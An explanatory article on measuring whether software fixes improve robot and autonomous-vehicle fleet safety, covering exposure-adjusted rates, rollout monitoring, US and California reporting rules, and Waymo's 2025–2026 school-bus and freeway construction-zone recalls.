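Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week, meets 3,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes an average of 1.5 of them. Its violation rate is 1.5 per million miles, or one per 2,000 encounters. The company then opens a freeway service, which adds another million miles a week but no school buses. The rate per mile halves, although the cars are no better at stopping for buses. Violations also almost disappear during school holidays, because the cars meet few stopped school buses.

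The count of encounters with buses shouldn't depend on the driving software, because a car that fails to recognise a bus may log neither the violation nor the encounter. Bus timetables or cameras on the buses can help identify encounters the car missed.

### How long a fix takes to prove

Suppose the whole fleet has been making 1.5 illegal passes a week, the operator installs a fix, and two weeks go by without another. If the cars still meet 3,000 buses a week and the fix had no effect, the operator would expect three violations in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or 5%. The result is therefore some evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how much the rate fell. A fix that only halved the rate would produce two weeks without a violation 22% of the time.

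After w clean weeks, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ w a week:

| Clean weeks | Highest plausible rate per week | Reduction shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | Barely any |
| 4 | 0.75 | Twofold |
| 10 | 0.3 | Fivefold |
| 20 | 0.15 | Tenfold |

A single violation during the 20 weeks would weaken the result to about a sixfold reduction. A fix that cuts the rate tenfold would still leave about three violations on average over that period, so the operator would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. To have a good chance of demonstrating a tenfold reduction in 20 weeks, the fix must reduce the rate by much more than tenfold.

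Two clean weeks are weaker evidence than the table suggests because the old rate is also uncertain. If the operator estimated it from 12 violations in eight weeks, the probability that all 12 would fall in the first eight of the ten weeks if the fix had no effect is 0.8^12, or about 7%. Operators also tend to order a fix after a bad run, which was probably partly bad luck, so the rate might have fallen a little even without the fix.

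All of this assumes equal exposure. If the two weeks fall in the holidays and the cars meet only 300 buses in total, there is an 86% chance of seeing no failures even if the fix does nothing.

### Watching rates without constant false alarms

An operator wants to check incident counts every day, but even an ordinary 5% test applied separately to each week's results would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A running score like the one in N-SCORE avoids this buildup of false alarms.

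Suppose the new version accounts for a quarter of the fleet's exposure. If both versions are equally safe, each incident has a 25% chance of involving the new one. If the new version is three times as dangerous, that chance rises to 50%. The score starts at 1 and changes after every incident:

- If the incident involved the new version, multiply the score by 50% ÷ 25% = 2.
- If it involved the old version, multiply the score by 50% ÷ 75% = ⅔.

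Five incidents in a row on the new version raise the score to 32. As with N-SCORE, a threshold of 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. An operator watching five counts could use a threshold of 100 for each to keep the overall risk at or below 5%.

Pausing a roll-out does little harm, so a lower threshold is reasonable. With a threshold of 5, three incidents in a row on the new version are enough to trigger a pause, and the chance of a needless pause is at most 20%.

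The calculation treats incidents as independent, so if ten cars make the same mistake at one junction on the same evening, engineers should count these as one incident in the score but still investigate all ten.

### A bad release or a changed environment

A storm that makes driving equally harder for both versions adds incidents to each in proportion, so it doesn't tend to push the score up. Comparing the two rates also helps engineers find the cause:

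| New version | Old version | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gets worse | Stays the same | The release |
| Gets worse | Gets equally worse | The environment, or something both versions share, such as a map |
| Gets worse | Gets slightly worse | A new condition that the release handles badly |
| Stays the same | Gets worse | A new condition that the release handles well |

An operator can compare the new version directly with the old one only while some robots still run the old one. Unless the old version has a known dangerous fault, the operator can leave, say, 5% of robots on it for a few weeks to continue the comparison. After that, the operator can only compare current performance with past performance under similar conditions, and the effects of a new kind of parcel or a change in traffic are easy to mistake for those of a bad release.

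### When to withdraw a release

Rollback makes sense when only the new version has the fault and the old one was acceptable. Narrowing the operational design domain works better when both versions have the fault, or when the fault occurs only in conditions the operator can recognise, such as flooded roads. If neither measure would remove a serious danger, the robots have to stop.

The old version may also be more dangerous than the new one. Suppose the new version cuts illegal passing of school buses from 1.5 times a week to 0.15, but stops needlessly on freeways once a week. Rolling back would end the freeway stops but return the school-bus violations to their earlier rate. Keeping the new version and taking the fleet off freeways would prevent the stops and keep the violations at the lower rate.

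A single case of serious harm, such as a collision with a pedestrian or a robot arm striking a worker, is reason enough for an operator to pause without waiting for a score to reach 20. Engineers can then find out whether it could happen again before operation resumes.

### Recalls after a software fix

In the United States, an operator may still have legal duties after it fixes or withdraws software. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, and the vehicles' owners, even if it has already repaired every vehicle.

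In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. NBC Washington reported that an update had reached every affected car by late December 2024, more than four months before the recall. The recall put the defect on the public record but required no further repair.

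A recall date is therefore a poor guide to when a fleet became safer. Anyone comparing incidents before and after a fix needs the dates when the software reached the cars. NHTSA can also investigate suspected defects itself and order a recall if a manufacturer refuses to make one. The agency scheduled a November 2026 workshop on speeding up recalls, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

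### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. For driverless cars, the deadlines are:

| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five calendar days after the company learns of it |
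| Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month |
| Lesser damage, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

An unverified claim or a news story can be enough to trigger the duty to report. The duty also covers crashes that a car allegedly contributed to without making contact, for example by braking suddenly in front of two other vehicles. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

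The order took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026) says the agency will keep the order in its current form while it plans a permanent regulation. The agency expects about 5,425 reports a year on crashes involving automated driving systems.

These reports are meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The order doesn't require companies to report near misses or total mileage, because NHTSA considers the extra burden too great for this purpose, though it can ask for mileage in an investigation. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything produces no crash report.

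Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that this can hide critical details. The objection seems right, because an outsider can't tell whether a release made the cars safer without knowing the version and how much it was driven.

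NHTSA may eventually collect better measures. A planned rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget would identify ways to predict and track the safety of automated driving systems.

### California's 2026 rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can now order some of the limits that an operator might choose for itself. Until April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When cars run by Cruise, a former driverless-taxi company, blocked emergency vehicles in August 2023, the DMV instead arranged a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Halving a fleet halves its exposure but doesn't make each car less likely to make a mistake.

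California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules on 28 April. The department can now reduce the number of autonomous cars in an area, restrict them to certain roads, weather or hours, or require a test driver or support staff on board. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. A company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

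To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the problem. The rules don't specify how much data is enough. For an incident that used to happen 1.5 times a week, the DMV would have to decide whether to accept two weeks without one or require closer to twenty.

The regulation that the California DMV adopted also links state permits to federal recalls. A company must send the state a copy of its defect report on the day it files it with NHTSA. The DMV may then immediately suspend the permit for the vehicles under an open recall of their driving system.

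Companies need approval before they expand to new areas, road types or hours, remove a weather restriction, or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. An ordinary software update within the approved conditions isn't on that list, so the company decides how to stage it.

California collects some of the information missing from the federal reports. Companies with deployed fleets must report their autonomous miles, system failures and immobilisations every quarter. Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. When the DMV investigates an incident, it can ask for the software version.

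The definitions still leave gaps. An immobilisation counts only if the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power outage would seem to qualify, because the cars drove on by themselves after the rest. Companies must also report hard braking, a useful sign of near misses, but only for vehicles on testing permits. Braking counts as hard if the vehicle's speed drops by at least 3 m/s while it brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher.

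The state's extra reports may not last. NHTSA says that its policy is to replace a patchwork of state laws with consistent federal requirements.

### Reporting for other robots

The federal crash order and California's rules cover road vehicles, so neither applies to a parcel arm or a humanoid in a warehouse. If a robot injures a worker, the employer's general duties apply. US employers must report a workplace death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an in-patient hospital admission within 24 hours.

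Those duties depend on the injury, whether or not a robot was involved. They don't require the employer to report the policy version, the number of rollouts or any earlier near misses. The EU Machinery Regulation will require a log of safety software versions, but this log won't show how many incidents occurred. Outsiders therefore have much less evidence about whether a release made a fleet safer for robot arms and humanoids than for driverless cars.

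## Two Waymo software fixes and what happened after them

Federal recall filings document two of Waymo's software repairs almost day by day. Each time, Waymo found a fault and updated every affected car, but more incidents of the same general kind followed. One fault came with a new software release, and the other appeared at freeway roadworks a few months after Waymo began driverless freeway service.

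### A new release and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, is extended. They must wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds back. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

In its report to NHTSA for recall 25E084, Waymo traced the fault to an interaction between a new prediction method and an existing feature meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The new method, introduced in a release dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to make room.

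This was a regression, because the old feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The recall therefore covers only the software from that release up to the 5 November release. Testing the prediction method alone might have missed the fault, since its predictions could be better on average and still activate the old feature at the wrong moment. Engineers would have had to test the whole encounter to find it, from the car's first braking until the bus stopped signalling.

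| Date | Event in the filing |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of illegal passes and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
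| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report, which covers 3,067 driving systems |

Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) dates the recall notice to 8 November and describes the recall as removing 3,067 robotaxis from the road. But according to the filing, the Safety Board had not yet decided on a recall in November, and the remedy was an update that every car already had.

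Waymo's own monitoring found the event of 22 September, which led to no citation. NHTSA's investigation record *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report about a car in Atlanta, also on 22 September. That car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down its other side. The two descriptions differ enough that they may concern separate events on the same day. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October and thought earlier incidents were likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo later linked the fault to 12 citations dated from 25 September to 14 November.

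The hotfix made staying still for a bus with active signals a higher priority than clearing the way for other vehicles. The filing doesn't mention any change to the prediction method. Waymo included other improvements to driving around school buses in the same update, which makes it harder to tell from later results which change helped. The filing refers to "successful validation" before the roll-out but doesn't describe the tests or their results.

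Waymo kept the cars in service throughout, so it never had to justify resuming service. The last car received the hotfix 18 days after the committee ordered it and eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo could have gone back to the software from before 20 August, which didn't have this fault, but that might have brought back other faults that the August release had fixed. The filing doesn't discuss this option.

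### Incidents after the school-bus fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes in the autumn. School Bus Fleet reported that five came after a 5 November letter in which, according to the district, Waymo gave assurances that updates were in place. Waymo only began the roll-out that day, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. If so, the assurance was premature, but those incidents are not evidence against the fix.

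The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children board and leave buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

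Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, well after the update had reached the whole fleet. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board, describes a different sequence of events from the fault that prompted the recall. The empty car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

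The hotfix could not have prevented this error, because the car stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer. A rule that kept the car still while its own cameras detected a stop arm might have helped, although the question suggests the software was uncertain about what the cameras showed. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its investigation also covers similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January.

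NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, on 6 November 2026. The agency found that most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when the roll-out ended. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* dates the query to 9 November, the day NHTSA announced it, and gives its scope as 2,895 vehicles.

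The finding shows that the update did not end the violations, but not that it had no effect, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the following year. US schools are open for about 36 weeks a year, so if the 30 incidents were spread evenly over those weeks, the rate fell from 2.5 a week to about 0.8. But if all 30 happened before March, within about 12 school weeks, the rate was still 2.5. NHTSA's summary gives neither the number of incidents nor their dates.

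Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Counting only from the start of April and excluding the summer holidays, that is about 20 weeks of school. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the original fault came at about 1.6 a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 over those 20 weeks. Receiving none is good evidence that something improved, provided that police and school districts were still looking for violations as carefully as before.

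But later changes may have contributed more to the improvement than the recall remedy did. Most of the reported incidents came after the November 2025 update, which suggests that the update wasn't enough. Waymo may have changed the software again, given its remote assistants better instructions, or both. In its brief statement to Reuters, Waymo didn't explain what the improvements were.

To compare the periods properly, an outsider would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, asked for this number for every vehicle, but neither the recall filing nor the agency's summary of the new query includes it. The letter also asked how Waymo had learned of each incident and what criteria remote assistants used to let a car proceed.

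### Freeway roadworks in spring

Waymo began freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, then expanded it to Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company's filings for two freeway recalls show that its robotaxis entered closed lanes or construction zones 24 times in 2026. The first 13 incidents appear in recall NHTSA 26E035 and the other 11 in recall 26E086, which Rivers and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describe.

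| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What the cars failed to respond to | Waymo's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Signs for closed ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it could handle closures better |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Cones closing a lane | Restricted freeway driving again and prepared new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles | Narrowed the operating conditions on 6 November |
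| 9 November | 3 | Cones around roadworks | Added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

The first response addressed the problem as it occurred in Phoenix, where the construction zones were planned in advance. An operator can put a planned closure on a map and route cars around it. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones that marked a closed lane. According to the filing, they did this because they failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would address only the first of these causes.

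Unlike the school-bus fault, the freeway fault doesn't appear to be a regression. The June recall covers fifth-generation driving systems dating back to March 2022, and Waymo didn't tie the problem to a particular release. Coned-off lanes are common on American freeways, but Waymo's freeway service was only about five months old when its vehicles first entered them. This suggests limited experience with a newly opened part of the operational design domain, although the filing doesn't describe the training data or identify a learned model as the cause. Because the service was so new, Waymo also had no earlier version known to handle these closures that it could restore.

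The filing doesn't explain how Waymo learned of the entries, but the company's safety committee met the day after the five entries in Phoenix on 19 April and the day after the seven in the Bay Area. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone in May, despite signs and lights, and that police chased it before it left the freeway.

### The June software and the return to freeways

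Published dates for the June recall differ because they refer to different steps. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), gives 12 June as the date of Waymo's report, while the first version of the filing with NHTSA is dated 17 June. The letter, also dated 17 June, describes the remedy as still under development, but according to the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo had begun updating cars on 16 June.

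The new software recognised construction zones better and gave avoiding them higher priority than other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside a zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Slowing down can limit the harm even when the car fails to recognise the zone at the entrance. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

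Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first software updates and four days before the last driverless car received one. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. The filing establishes the start date, and the later report may reflect a gradual reopening to passengers.

The filing contains no test results to support the decision to return. It doesn't report how many coned-off lanes the updated cars met with a person at the wheel, how many they handled correctly, or what score they had to reach. Waymo had restricted freeway driving, so the absence of new entries between 19 May and 25 June was not evidence that the fix worked.

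### Eleven more entries

The second freeway recall lists entries from 1 October, about 14 weeks after the cars began to return. It is unclear from Rivers's account whether there were any in between. If there were none, eleven entries in 40 days would suggest that something changed in the autumn. A later release could have weakened the June fix, the cars could have driven many more freeway miles, or they could have met kinds of closure that the fix didn't cover. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the software version for each entry and a count of the closures that cars passed correctly.

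The mention of patrol vehicles is some evidence that the cars met new kinds of closure. On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic across the whole freeway. The road ahead can look open, with no cones or signs, and the patrol cars' movements may be the only indication of the closure. Waymo could not have mapped such a closure in advance.

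Accounts of that week conflict. Associated Press (2026), citing California's motor vehicle department, reports that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, the day before the traffic break. CBS News places the construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and Engadget describes the three entries as separate occasions. The recall accounts give eight entries between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. The events of 5 and 6 November are probably among the eight, with the three on 9 November coming later, but both groups number three, so someone may have misdated one of them.

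If the recall dates are right, Waymo's first restriction didn't work either. According to Tiền Phong, the company adjusted its operating conditions on 6 November to make its cars less likely to enter closed lanes, and three cars entered one three days later. Such a restriction works only if the operator knows where the closed lanes are. Waymo eventually had to keep its cars off freeways altogether, which doesn't require that knowledge.

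### The ban and the second freeway recall

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 and announced the ban on 17 November. It called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard" because workers, vehicles and equipment were present there. The department told CBS News that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective action after May.

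Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported on 17 November that Waymo had paused freeway service nationwide and that its cars had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. The pause may have begun earlier. Tiền Phong reports that all 4,488 affected cars had an interim remedy by 11 November, and Rivers says the remedy was to keep them off freeways.

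Waymo filed the freeway recall, 26E086, on 19 November, along with a separate recall for police hand signals. The freeway recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. As of 30 November, Waymo had restricted the cars but had no permanent remedy, according to Rivers. It has kept expanding its other service. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that it opened rides to teenagers in six more cities.

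### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane entries in the autumn, and no collisions from the recalled school-bus behaviour. It also said in its school-bus filing that the sensors and software for avoiding people were still working fully as the cars passed the buses. This matters because an illegal pass is less dangerous if the car still stops for a child who steps out.

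But eleven entries without a crash are weak evidence about how dangerous an entry is. Even if the entries were independent, a collision rate as high as 24% per entry would be plausible at 95% confidence. The danger also depends on where workers are standing, which a car that hasn't recognised the construction zone is unlikely to predict well.

Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Even if the company's own comparisons are accurate, they average over all its driving, which is more than half a million trips a week. A fault that affects a few cars a week would hardly change these averages, especially if it hasn't yet caused a crash.

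Before deciding on the December recall, the Safety Board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, though the filing gives no figures. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers helps to judge how much risk the fault added, but judging whether the hotfix worked requires comparing Waymo's cars before and after it.

### What Waymo has to demonstrate now

The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The state also barred driverless testing on freeways, so Waymo can't collect that evidence in California with empty cars. The company told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

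Supervised driving can give the cars many encounters with real cones and patrol cars at much lower risk, although whenever a specialist takes over, the company will have to estimate what the car would have done. A convincing submission would list every closure the cars met and every takeover near one, along with the software version. It would also need to include closures that appeared without warning, which mapping planned roadworks can't handle.
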